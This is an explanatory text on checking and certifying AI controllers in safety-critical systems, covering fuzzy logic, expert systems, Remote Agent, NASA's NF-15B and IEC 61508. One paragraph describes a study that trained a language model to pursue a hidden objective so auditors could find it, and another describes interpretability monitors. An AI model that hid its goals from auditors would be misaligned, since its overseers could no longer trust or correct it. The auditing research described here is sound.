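Rules are easier to check when they are all prohibitions, as in ELEKTRA's list. An extra rule can then block more commands but cannot allow one that another rule forbids, so reviewers can judge each rule largely by itself, though they still have to notice when one is missing.

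### Checking the data behind a learned model

The nuclear guidelines were meant to cover neural networks too. EPRI reasoned that much of any AI system is conventional software. The program that loads and runs a network is conventional, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights. The weights take the place of the knowledge base, the one part of an expert system that conventional methods did not suit.

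People can, however, inspect the examples used to train the model. Some faults in rule bases have close equivalents in training data. Duplicate pictures are like redundant rules, identical pictures with different labels are like conflicting rules, and a set with no pictures of wet roads at night is like a rule base that doesn't cover that condition. Software can easily find the duplicates and conflicts. Gaps are harder to find because someone has to think of the missing condition first.

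Checking the examples one by one still does not reveal what a model will learn from all of them together. Suppose every picture of a pedestrian was taken by day and every picture of an empty road at night. A reviewer would find every label correct, but a network can classify all the pictures correctly by learning to tell day from night, and it may then miss a pedestrian in the dark.

### Turning a network back into rules

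Rule extraction tries to put a trained network into a form people can read. A program runs the network on many inputs and builds a set of rules or a decision tree that gives the same outputs. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published Trepan, a well-known method of this kind, in 1996.

Rules extracted from a network only approximate it. If the rules match the network on 98% of inputs and the network makes 10,000 decisions a day, they misdescribe about 200 of those decisions, which may include the unusual situations that matter most for safety. Adding rules improves the match but makes the set harder to read. If a short set matched perfectly, engineers could use it instead of the network.

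Extraction also needs inputs that mean something to a reader, as in "if the flow is low and the vessel is hot". A condition on the brightness of pixel 4,017 is not useful. The method therefore works better for networks whose inputs are a few instrument readings than for networks that process images or text.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of a neural network, partly to find parts whose meaning people can state, as they can with a rule in an expert system. A part may be a single neuron, but one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for patterns of activity across many neurons.

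Finding such parts is evidence only that people can read them one by one. A neuron's effect depends on the many other neurons active at the same time, much as the effect of rule 5 depended on rules 2 and 3.

Researchers can test these tools with planted faults, as SAIC did with rule bases. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, using methods that included interpretability tools and searches of the training data. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. Access to the model's internals and training data seems to have helped, but one planted fault in one model is weak evidence of how many faults such an investigation would miss.

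Interpretability tools can also monitor a model in service, whereas a reviewer reads a rule base beforehand to try to foresee the system's behaviour. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity examines each case as it occurs, so it may catch a bad decision that no reviewer foresaw. Unlike ELEKTRA's safety channel, though, it has no complete list of forbidden actions to check against, and its reading of the activity can be wrong.

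## Failures in cases the rules did not cover

Reviewers can check the written rules, but they easily overlook a case that no rule covers. A program is brittle if it gives a confident wrong answer, or no answer, in cases just outside those its developers considered.

The earlier rule that a pump with low suction pressure has a blocked suction line was written by a specialist who had seen many blocked lines but never a dry intake. If the plant draws its water from a river and a drought lowers the river below the intake, the suction pressure drops and the program wrongly reports a blocked line. It then advises starting the standby pump, which has its own line but would not help because it draws from the same river.

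Brittleness differs from a coding fault or a wrong specification because developers have nothing to check the program against until someone thinks of the missing case. With a coding fault, such as "greater than" typed instead of "less than", they can compare the program with its design. With a wrong specification, the program does what its owners asked, but they asked for the wrong thing, such as protecting the pump when cooling the vessel should come first. Developers can look for that error by comparing the specification with what the plant needs.

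A fuzzy controller is less brittle in cases that fall between its rules because it blends neighbouring ones, but blending doesn't help outside the range the rules cover. In the tank example, a burst pipe might push the level error to 60 cm. "Large" then holds fully, so the controller opens the valve by 10% and sends more water out through the break. If no membership function covers an input, every rule fires to degree 0 and the formula for the command becomes 0 ÷ 0. Engineers have to decide in advance what the controller should do in that case, such as hold its last command or call an operator.

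### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

One closely studied failure of an AI controller was a coding fault. In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent run its Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Ground staff gave it goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation, and it worked out the commands. A planner drew up a schedule of tasks, an executive turned each task into commands, and a third program diagnosed equipment faults. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), a validation report by the program's developers, distinguishes it from an expert system because it reasoned from general descriptions of the spacecraft rather than from rules that prescribed each response. Engineers still had to write those descriptions.

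Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May. It made a plan, coped with a simulated camera fault and started the ion engine. By seven the next morning, engineers could see that it had not shut the engine down on schedule.

The executive ran several tasks at once, and two of them depended on signals from each other. Before going to sleep, a task compared a running count of signals with the count it had last recorded, so that it would not miss one. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how this precaution failed:

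1. The first task checks the count, finds no new signal and decides to wait.
2. Before it starts waiting, the processor switches to the second task, which sends its signal. The count goes up, but there is no sleeping task for the signal to wake.
3. The first task resumes where it left off and goes to sleep, although its check is now out of date.
4. The second task waits for a signal that only the first can send.

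Both tasks then wait forever, which is called a deadlock. The fix is to put the check and the wait in a critical section, which is code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

The fault appears only if the processor switches tasks in the brief moment between the check and the wait. The journalist John McHale quotes a developer as saying that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing it. By the formula for failure-free trials, 3,000 clean runs rule out a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or higher with 95% confidence, but only if the runs resemble real use. Havelund and colleagues point out that the order in which tasks run is very sensitive to the operating environment, so the ground tests may never have produced the timing that occurred in flight.

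The deadlock did no damage. Remote Agent's designers had given ground staff and the spacecraft's own fault protection a single command that disabled it completely. The spacecraft was healthy, so engineers left the software running while they collected data. They halted it at 4:10 that afternoon (SpaceDaily, 1999). They soon found the cause and wrote a correction, but the mission's managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. The managers judged another deadlock very unlikely in a shorter run, so Remote Agent ran for six more hours on 21 May with the known fault uncorrected and a contingency procedure ready. During that run, a message about the engine was lost, and Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. The error happened to be harmless, and the experiment met all its objectives.

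NASA researchers had found the same kind of fault two years earlier, in 1997. Havelund and colleagues examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that explores every order in which concurrent tasks can run. They needed about 12 person-weeks to reduce 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and about a week to check it. They found five errors, one of which involved the same gap between a check and a wait. The code that failed in flight was in a different part of the executive, and the developers wrote it after the 1997 analysis had ended.

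After the failure, the group set itself a test. It received the executive's source code on a Friday, knowing only that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive. By Sunday morning it had a model that reproduced the deadlock. Some members had recognised the pattern from 1997.

### A planner outside its tested range

Remote Agent was also brittle, but engineers discovered this on the ground. They had tested the planner on turns of at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. The project also shortened the main experiment from six days to two, which removed the spare time between tasks. The planner then sometimes had so many possibilities to search that it ran out of time before producing a plan, even though its code was working correctly in most of these cases.

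One failure depended on the exact combination of three quantities: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of the first turn. The automatically generated tests had covered interactions between only two quantities at a time. Checking that each quantity was within its normal range would not have revealed the problem either.

Bernard and colleagues report that the engineers then looked for moments when a new plan would have to take a different shape. They found 25 and ran 88 tests at or around them, although Remote Agent might need a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. The tests exposed two more bugs. They also suggested that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, or about 14 minutes in two days, and the team prepared a procedure for handling such a failure.

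Having no plan was a tolerable failure because the spacecraft waited in a safe configuration while the planner worked. An unsuitable plan that looked valid would have been harder to notice.

### Rules that nobody kept up to date

Gaps also open after a program enters service, when the equipment changes but the rules are not updated. Some of the best figures on this come from XCON, an expert system that checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers and worked out where each component should go. XCON was not a safety system, and a mistake might mean only that an order lacked an essential part.

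Polit's *R1 And Beyond* reports that XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it from Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, about 1,000 a year or so later, and 2,500 by 1984. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) put the total at 6,200, with about half the rules changing every year, or roughly 12 every working day. The number of pairs of rules that might conflict had grown from about 281,000 in 1980 to 19 million. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC developed a new rule language and began writing a successor in it.

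The work also required unusual skills. Most of the DEC engineers who took over XCON were not AI specialists, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from the university. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, add that the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC split the rules into modules that staff could specialise in. Their own program, for AT&T's telephone equipment, stored product knowledge in a language that automatically detected many contradictions.

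Many other expert systems received less care. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up some of the first commercial systems and found that most fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. The main causes were that users did not accept the systems, developers left, organisations struggled to move from development to maintenance, and priorities changed. Poor technical or economic performance did not explain most of the losses.

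A control room is exposed to the same pressures described in Gill's survey, though the survey was not specifically about industrial plants. Suppose a plant replaces a pump after the engineer who wrote the rules has left. The program keeps comparing the new pump's readings with the old one's normal readings and raises false alarms. The operators learn to ignore the program, and may then ignore a correct alarm too.

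### Elkan's prediction about fuzzy controllers

Fuzzy controllers largely avoided these problems. In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, the computer scientist Charles Elkan (1993) gave fuzzy logic little of the credit, arguing that the controllers worked because they were far simpler than other knowledge-based systems. Elkan predicted that larger fuzzy controllers would run into the same problems of scale. *IEEE Expert* magazine printed a revised version of the paper (1994) with replies from 22 other researchers.

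Fuzzy controllers in service had fewer than 100 rules and often fewer than 20. Their rules led straight from sensor readings to commands, without chaining, and engineers or learning algorithms tuned the numbers in them through repeated trials. Elkan argued that these features let engineers work out what to change when a controller performs badly, because there are few rules to check, each affects only a small range of situations, and a small change to a number produces a small change in behaviour. Assilian's quick correction of the steam engine's rules fits this account. Elkan thought that other numerical rules, tuned in the same way, would probably have worked as well.

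Elkan also argued that fuzzy logic would cause trouble in long chains of reasoning. Suppose "the pressure is high" holds to degree 0.2 and "the valve is open" to degree 0.4. Ordinary logic treats the following two statements as equivalent, but the usual fuzzy operations give them different degrees:

| Statement | Degree |
|---|---|
| It is not true that the pressure is high and the valve is not open | 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8 |
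| The valve is open, or the pressure is not high and the valve is not open | max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6 |

Replacing one wording with the other would change the result, and later rules in a chain could build on the difference. Zadeh replied that the equivalence relies on the law of the excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. That law does not hold in fuzzy logic, so a developer who accepts fuzzy logic has no grounds for treating the two wordings as interchangeable. The dispute hardly affects a simple controller, because it never chains its rules.

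Hamid Berenji of NASA replied that having few rules is a strength of fuzzy control, not a sign of immaturity. Each fuzzy rule covers a wide range of conditions, and the controller blends rules for conditions that fall between them. Berenji also pointed to more ambitious, layered controllers, including one for a helicopter. Mamdani, who had helped start the field, accused Elkan of treating a lack of complexity as a defect, arguing that what matters in industry is whether a product works. Elkan answered that these controllers' success depended on their simplicity, which was why more complex ones would struggle.

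Elkan's best argument is that the number of rules grows too quickly as inputs are added. If each input has five grades, a full table needs 25 rules for two inputs and 390,625 for eight. Elkan doubted that blending could reduce the knowledge needed by more than about a factor of ten, which would still leave some 39,000 rules. Arranging controllers in layers reduces the number far more. Two controllers with four inputs each need 1,250 rules in total, plus the rules of a third controller that combines their results. But one controller's output then becomes another's input, so engineers lose the direct link between rule and command that made tuning easy.

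The steam engine's 24 rules and the 35 situations at BR1 fit Elkan's description of a small, shallow controller, so these early successes cannot settle the argument. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk later rejected Elkan's distinction between controllers and expert systems as unfounded, but added that supporters of fuzzy logic still had to make a positive case for it.

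### Why a clean safety record shows little

Investigators have attributed few accidents to fuzzy controllers or expert systems. The Patriot shootings are a borderline case. This record offers little reassurance about the techniques, because engineers usually relied on a protection system or an operator for safety.

Suppose 100 plants each run a fuzzy controller for 20 years, and each controller issues one dangerous command a year. If the protection system fails to stop one in 10,000 of these commands, we should expect 0.2 accidents from this cause. The chance of having none is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. If each controller issued a dangerous command only once in ten years, the chance would be 98%. A record with no accidents is therefore only weak evidence that the controllers rarely issue dangerous commands.

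Counts of protection trips, blocked commands and rejected advice would be better evidence, because these happen more often than accidents, but few of the published accounts give them. Systems that fell into disuse also provide little evidence, because people stopped using them before they could build up a long record.

### Learned models cover more cases but fail less predictably

Learned models are much less brittle than rule-based systems. In the pump example, a rule about a "blocked" filter never fired because the other rules used the word "clogged". A language model handles such synonyms easily and can answer questions its developers never considered.

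A learned model's errors are harder to foresee than an expert system's. An expert system with a missing rule fails the same way each time, so an engineer can reproduce the failure and add the rule. A learned model may answer a question correctly and then get a slightly different version wrong.

Testing each question only once can miss this weakness, which matters for safety because a controller makes similar decisions many times. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would score about 97% on such a test, but it would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time.

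Good performance in most situations also does not show which situations a model will mishandle. Waymo's driverless cars had handled millions of miles of ordinary traffic, but in 2026 several drove into a freeway construction closure.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If developers cannot list a model's weak points, they can try to detect inputs that are unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection) and fall back on something safer. For a fuzzy controller, detection can be as simple as checking whether any rule fires strongly. A neural network produces an answer for almost any input, so its developers need another signal.

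A network's own confidence is one possible signal that an input is unfamiliar. In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that image classifiers tend to be less confident about unfamiliar pictures than about pictures they classify correctly. A detector can therefore flag answers below a confidence threshold, but it will miss mistakes made with high confidence.

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs can score a picture for each animal and convert the difference between the scores, d, into a confidence of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)) in the higher-scoring one. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. The confidences for cat and dog always add up to 100%, so the classifier cannot assign any to "neither". In 2025 Yucen Lily Li and colleagues pointed out that such a classifier may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs.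 They made a similar criticism of detectors that use a network's internal features to identify unfamiliar inputs, because training on cats and dogs does not require the network to learn what distinguishes both animals from everything else.

Another approach is to train a second model to estimate how probable each input is. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they had learned from. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that under some conditions, such as when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably.

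Even a fairly accurate detector of unfamiliar inputs can raise too many false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. In a million inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises about 50,000 false alarms. Operators would soon stop trusting it. Engineers can make the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more unfamiliar inputs. They can also restrict the operating domain to make unfamiliar inputs rarer, but then a larger share of the alarms will be false.

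## Whether a controller may change while in service

Detecting an unfamiliar input does not prepare a controller for the next one. Engineers can correct the controller and install a new version, or they can let it adjust itself while it runs. Controllers fall into three groups according to how much they may change in service:

- A fixed controller keeps the same rules and numbers. A frozen model belongs in this group.
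- A tuned controller adjusts a few named numbers within set bounds.
- A learning controller works out new behaviour from the data it receives.

A fixed controller can still behave differently in different conditions. Many aircraft use gain scheduling, in which the flight computer looks up the gains stored for the current speed and altitude. Gains are the multipliers that turn an error into a correction. Jacklin explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008) that engineers can test each stored set in the conditions it was chosen for. But they can't store a set for every way a wing might be damaged.

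### Why approval attaches to one configuration

Tests, reviews and proofs are evidence about the version of a controller that engineers examined. Suppose a regulator approves a learning controller on Monday, and by Friday the controller has changed 20 of its own parameters. Nobody has tested the changed version, and a count of failure-free runs would have to restart. A fixed configuration also lets investigators reproduce a failure.

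Jacklin went through 25 items in DO-178B, the guidance the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applied to flight software, and judged six harder to satisfy for learning controllers. They included stating the requirements and writing the test cases. Configuration management was not among the six, presumably because the program code stays the same while the numbers it uses change.

Some standard measurements also don't work for learning controllers. For example, engineers normally calculate how much stronger a controller's response could become before the system turned unstable. Jacklin points out that this margin is meaningless for a learning controller because "the system is never constant". As of 2008, the FAA had not certified any learning flight controller for civil airspace.

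### Self-tuning fuzzy controllers for reactors

Nuclear researchers tried more modest changes. Ruan describes a method by Sharif Heger and colleagues for tuning a fuzzy controller of reactor power. The rules came from operators' statements about the power error, how fast it was changing, and how long the control rods had been moving in one direction. Tuning moved only the centres of the output sets, the numbers that define actions such as "a small insertion". This improved control about equally when raising and lowering power, both in simulation and in real tests. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute tuned a steam generator's water-level controller by adjusting a scaling factor, and tried it on a nuclear simulator.

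Sharif Heger's method was easier to defend than open-ended learning because operators could still read and approve every rule, and engineers knew in advance which few numbers would change. If they set a range for each number, they could calculate the limits of the controller's commands before it entered service.

In the tank example, one rule opens the valve by 2% and the other by 10%. Suppose a tuner may vary the first figure between 1% and 3% and the second between 8% and 12%. At an error of 8 cm, where the rules fire to degrees 0.7 and 0.3, the extreme commands are:

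- lowest: 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 8% = 3.1%
- highest: 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 12% = 5.7%

Whatever the tuner does, the command at this error stays between these values. Engineers can repeat the calculation for every other error.

Limits on the commands do not guarantee stability. To guarantee it, engineers would need something like a single Lyapunov function that works at all the extreme settings. Even a system that adjusts only its own gains, like the flight control system on NASA's X-15 rocket plane, can become dangerous. In 1967 an X-15 went into a spin after an electrical disturbance and confusion about its heading. As the aircraft came out of the spin, the control system began to oscillate, and the oscillation kept the system from lowering its pitch gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

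### The neural network on NASA's F-15

NASA went further with the NF-15B, the modified F-15 mentioned earlier, whose neural networks learned in flight. Ladkin writes that such a network also helped to steer an MD-11 airliner by engine thrust alone in the 1990s. But NASA's summary, in *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System*, describes a system that set thrust using the pilot's commands and measurements of the aircraft's motion, and mentions no neural network.

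The NF-15B's conventional controller compared the aircraft's response with the response its designers wanted, and corrected the difference. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, explain that three small networks added further corrections for roll, pitch and yaw. Each network multiplied its inputs, such as the response error, by weights and added the results. The three had only 23 weights between them. Every 0.0125 seconds, the software changed each weight by

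−G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight) × 0.0125

G sets the speed of learning. The first term in the brackets keeps changing the weight while the error persists, and the term with L pulls the weight back towards zero so it does not grow without limit. The new weights could strengthen an existing correction or create a new link, for example by making a roll command affect pitch.

The networks ran on a single computer with no backup. The engineers worried most that a fault would move a control surface suddenly and hold it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the safeguards. The aircraft returned to its conventional control laws whenever it left a set range of altitudes, speeds, angles or forces. In a simulation of a false pitch-up command, however, this check disconnected the network at 6 g,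 and momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", a moving window around the network's command. The command could change quickly inside the window. The window slowly followed the command, so the network could still build up a large, steady correction for a jammed surface. If the command reached the edge, it could move no faster than the window, and learning stopped. If it stayed there for a tenth to a quarter of a second, depending on the axis, the system disconnected the network. With this limiter, the simulated fault produced only about 2.3 g.

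Engineers also limited the size of the weights and gave the learning process a dead zone, a range of small errors that it ignored. To set the dead zone, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and added 20% to the errors they saw.

Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the pilot had three ways to disengage the system. Pilots tested disengagement during 3 g turns and rolls, and the aircraft's reactions were benign. Switching the network on with a simulated failure was deliberately harder. It took up to 14 switch and button actions, and the control room checked each selection.

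### Mixed results in flight

In 2006 two pilots flew the aircraft in formation while its software held the left stabilator still. Stabilators are tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With one of them frozen, moving the stick forward or back produced more roll than pitch. The pilots rated how well they could hold their position on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Where pilot B gave separate ratings for pitch and roll, the table shows both:

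| Frozen position | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (trim) | 3 | 3 | 4 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | pitch 4, roll 4 |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement. At 2 degrees, pilot A said the aircraft felt much like an undamaged one, but pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response get out of phase and amplify each other.

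The network also had less to correct than its designers expected because the pilots were learning too. Pilot A rated the aircraft 5 when first flying it with the stabilator frozen at trim and the network off. On a later flight with the same failure, Pilot A gave it the 3 shown in the table.

The engineers traced pilot B's oscillation at 2 degrees by putting the final weights into a mathematical model and holding them constant. One weight in the pitch network, which carried a roll signal into pitch, had grown to 0.33. It reduced an unwanted pitching motion but distorted the roll response. A larger weight in the roll network, which the weight limits allowed, would have restored the normal response. That weight had adjusted when the failure began, but it did not grow further during the formation task because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even in the oscillation. A smaller dead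 zone would have let the network respond to these errors but might have made it too sensitive.

These results make it hard to decide what a regulator would be approving. Before the networks adapted, the aircraft should have responded to small stick movements in much the same way with any of the three failures. The same software then produced different weights in different flights, and some of the resulting controllers were worse than having no network. The weights worked in combination, and none corresponded to a rule that a pilot could have reviewed, even though the system might resemble a tuned controller because it had so few weights, each within a limit.

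### Why engineers relied on simulation

According to Larson and colleagues, NASA's stability proof for the NF-15B's learning method guaranteed limits on the weights and on the error between the desired and actual response. But an error within such limits can still make an aircraft unpleasant or dangerous to fly. Jacklin adds that such proofs depend on a model of the aircraft, which damage can invalidate, and do not show how fast the controller will learn. Speed matters because even the right correction may be no use to a pilot in trouble if the controller learns it too slowly.

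Jacklin explains that faster learning is also risky, because a network that keeps learning when the controller is working well can drift away from a good solution. The remaining errors are small by then and may be mostly sensor noise. Engineers can stop the learning when errors are small, as the dead zone did, or deliberately disturb the aircraft to produce useful data, which makes it fly less smoothly. They generally find the compromise by trial and error in a simulator.

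In a 2010 account that Ladkin quotes, Nguyen and Jacklin describe Monte Carlo simulation as the current method of verifying these controllers. Engineers simulate many combinations of conditions, often chosen at random. They need a simulator that imitates the pilot, the network and the damaged aircraft well, but they do not need a formula for the combined behaviour of all three.

As with an expert system's inputs, there are too many combinations of weights to test them all. Trying five values for each of the NF-15B's 23 weights would take about 12 million billion runs at a single speed and altitude. Random sampling needs far fewer runs to estimate an average failure rate, but it can miss a rare, dangerous combination. Aviation authorities often want failure rates below one in a billion. By the formula for failure-free trials, demonstrating such a rate would take about 3 billion runs without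 a failure, even with a perfect simulator.

Engineers can choose their runs more systematically. Larson and colleagues inserted a false command at a different point in each run, moving it by half a second each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. NASA's RASCLE tool changes the simulated conditions in the direction that reduces stability fastest. It finds weak points sooner than random sampling does, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

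### When a frozen controller becomes unsafe

Freezing a controller keeps the evidence for it valid, but only while the plant and its surroundings stay the same. Machines wear out, suppliers change materials and new kinds of vehicle appear on the roads. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues argue for adaptive neural controllers because they can handle slow deterioration and catastrophic changes, though only proper verification and validation can make them safe to use.

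The invented plant in the discussion of stability proofs became unstable when its valve had only a quarter of the expected effect. Suppose the valve wears and loses 5% of its original effect each year. After 14 years, the deviation from the target still shrinks by 1% a step. A year later, the valve has a quarter of its original effect and the deviation grows, even though the controller has not changed.

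For slow changes like this, engineers do not need a controller that learns in service. They can monitor the valve and either repair it or retune the controller, testing the retuned version before installing it. A learning controller might even hide the wear by compensating for it until no further compensation is possible.

Sudden damage is a better argument for learning in service, because a pilot who has just lost a control surface cannot wait for a software update. Jacklin suggests narrowing what the controller has to do, or monitoring its learning in flight. A system that the pilot switches on might also be easier to get approved than one that is always active. If it starts only after serious damage, its mistakes matter less on ordinary flights, although it still has to adapt better than the pilot would alone.

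### Current rules for learned models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that learn before approval and then stay fixed in service. A manufacturer can still collect data during flights and train a new version, but has to treat the new version as a change to the approved design.

The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The maker writes a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

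The plan for a hypothetical program that detects strokes in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the new version still detects at least 92% of the strokes in a separate test set. As with a self-tuning fuzzy controller, the limits are known beforehand, but they apply to measured performance instead of individual parameters. The test set therefore has to reveal any harm the retraining does. If only 5% of its strokes are in young patients, the program could miss all of them and still pass.

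The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, permits learning. Before sale, however, an independent body must assess any safety component that carries out a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether the term covers a model that learned before sale and is now frozen.

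### Frozen language models that still change

Freezing a simple controller's parameters fixes its behaviour, but a language model with frozen parameters can still behave differently depending on its context, the text it receives along with the question. This context may include instructions, documents and notes from earlier conversations.

An assistant can learn in service even if none of its model's parameters change. Suppose an assistant advises maintenance staff at a pumping station, and a technician tells it that the vibration alarm on pump 3 is usually false. The assistant saves this in its memory. A month later the alarm sounds because a bearing is failing, and the assistant retrieves the note and advises another technician to ignore the alarm. A revised manual in its document library, or an update to a search tool that another company runs, could alter its advice in the same way.

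The approved configuration therefore has to include the instructions, documents, memory and tool versions as well as the model. Engineers can lock most of these, clear the memory after each job, or have a person review new notes before the assistant uses them. They can also repeat their tests whenever any of these parts changes. But they cannot lock the questions that staff ask or the live data the assistant reads. A fuzzy controller's inputs, such as a water level, also vary but cannot change its rules, whereas the text a language model receives can contain new instructions.

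## What safety standards allowed and advised against

Regulators' preference for configurations that do not change in service also appears in IEC 61508. Its table of software architecture techniques advises against only two, and both let a system change its own response while running. One is dynamic reconfiguration, in which software moves its tasks to whatever computing resources still work after a failure. The other is "artificial intelligence fault correction". Many engineers have read the second entry as a ban on AI, although it covers only the use of AI to correct faults.

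### What "not recommended" requires

The standard grades each technique separately for each SIL. IEC (1997), a late committee draft of part 3, defines four grades: highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation either way (–) and "positively not recommended" (NR). These lines come from its table on software architecture:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
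| Fault detection and diagnosis | – | R | HR | HR |
| Diverse programming | R | R | R | HR |
| Safety bag | – | R | R | R |
| Artificial intelligence fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

A developer who wants to use an NR technique or leave out an HR one has to write down the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor, who judges independently whether the system meets the standard. On paper, then, using AI fault correction at SIL 3 takes no more justification than omitting fault detection. The 2010 edition kept the same grades for AI, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an Analog Devices blog post by one of the chip maker's engineers.

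An NR grade can still deter a company from using a technique. Suppose a team building a SIL 2 shutdown system wants to include a program that repairs faulty sensor readings. The team has to explain why a conventional technique is not adequate, what errors the program could make and what would catch them. If the assessor rejects the program late in the project, the team has to redesign the system. The 1997 draft also tells assessors to consider whether developers "use methods, languages and tools they fully understand", which is hard to show when the technique is new.

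The grade may also matter outside the project. Ladkin observes that courts and other organisations treat IEC documents as an indication of how the profession thinks things should be done, even when a document contains only guidance. After an accident, a company that chose an NR technique might have to defend that choice to people who had never heard its assessor's reasons.

### What the entry on AI describes

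Part 7 of the standard explains each technique. Its entry on AI fault correction, in the 2000 edition that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted, gives the aim as reacting to possible hazards "in a very flexible way" by combining several methods and process models with some safety analysis while the system runs. The entry covers predicting faults from trends, correcting them, and supporting maintenance and supervision. It cites a 1986 paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, so its drafters were probably thinking of rule-based programs.

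In the tank from the earlier examples, suppose the level reading drops from 80 cm to 20 cm in one second. An expert system with a model of the tank calculates that the outlet could not drain it so fast, infers that the sensor has failed and substitutes an estimate of 79 cm, so production continues. A conventional protection system would reject the reading, close the inlet valve and wait for a repair. The expert system avoids an unnecessary shutdown if the sensor really has failed, but if the tank has burst, it hides the leak and keeps the liquid flowing.

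The entry describes AI as a very efficient support for these tasks in diverse channels, which do the same job in different ways. Developers can derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it. According to the entry, this can also prevent a common kind of fault, where people writing a specification already have a design in mind and build its assumptions into the requirements.

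After these benefits, the entry refers to the negative recommendation and to a warning about error-correcting codes. The warning is that a safety-related system should normally discard faulty data rather than try to correct it, because only some errors can be corrected properly.

A simple code shows the reason. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so that 1 becomes 111. If one copy flips on the way, a majority vote restores the right value, but if two flip, the vote "corrects" the message to the wrong one. With an independent 1% chance that each copy flips, the two policies compare as follows:

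| Policy | Receiver accepts a wrong bit | Receiver discards the bit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by majority vote | 3 times in 10,000 | Never |
| Discard unless all three copies agree | Once in 1 million | 3 times in 100 |

Discarding faulty data instead of correcting it makes wrong values about 300 times rarer but causes many more interruptions. This trade-off suits a train or a tank, which can stop safely, better than an aircraft in flight, where losing the data may be as dangerous as a wrong correction. If the advice against AI fault correction has the same basis, as the cross-reference suggests, it is strongest where the system can easily reach a safe state.

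### Whether the standard bans AI

The NR grade can be read narrowly, as covering only AI that corrects faults while the system runs. This reading fits the technique's name and its place in the table among other methods for tolerating faults, such as recovery blocks. The same table recommends safety bags from SIL 2 upwards, and ELEKTRA's safety bag was an expert system that blocked unsafe commands but did not repair them. According to a note to another table in the 1997 draft, readers must not assume that a technique is excluded because that table omits it.

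However, the entry also mentions supervision and maintenance, so an assessor could apply it to a program that only warns of a failing sensor.

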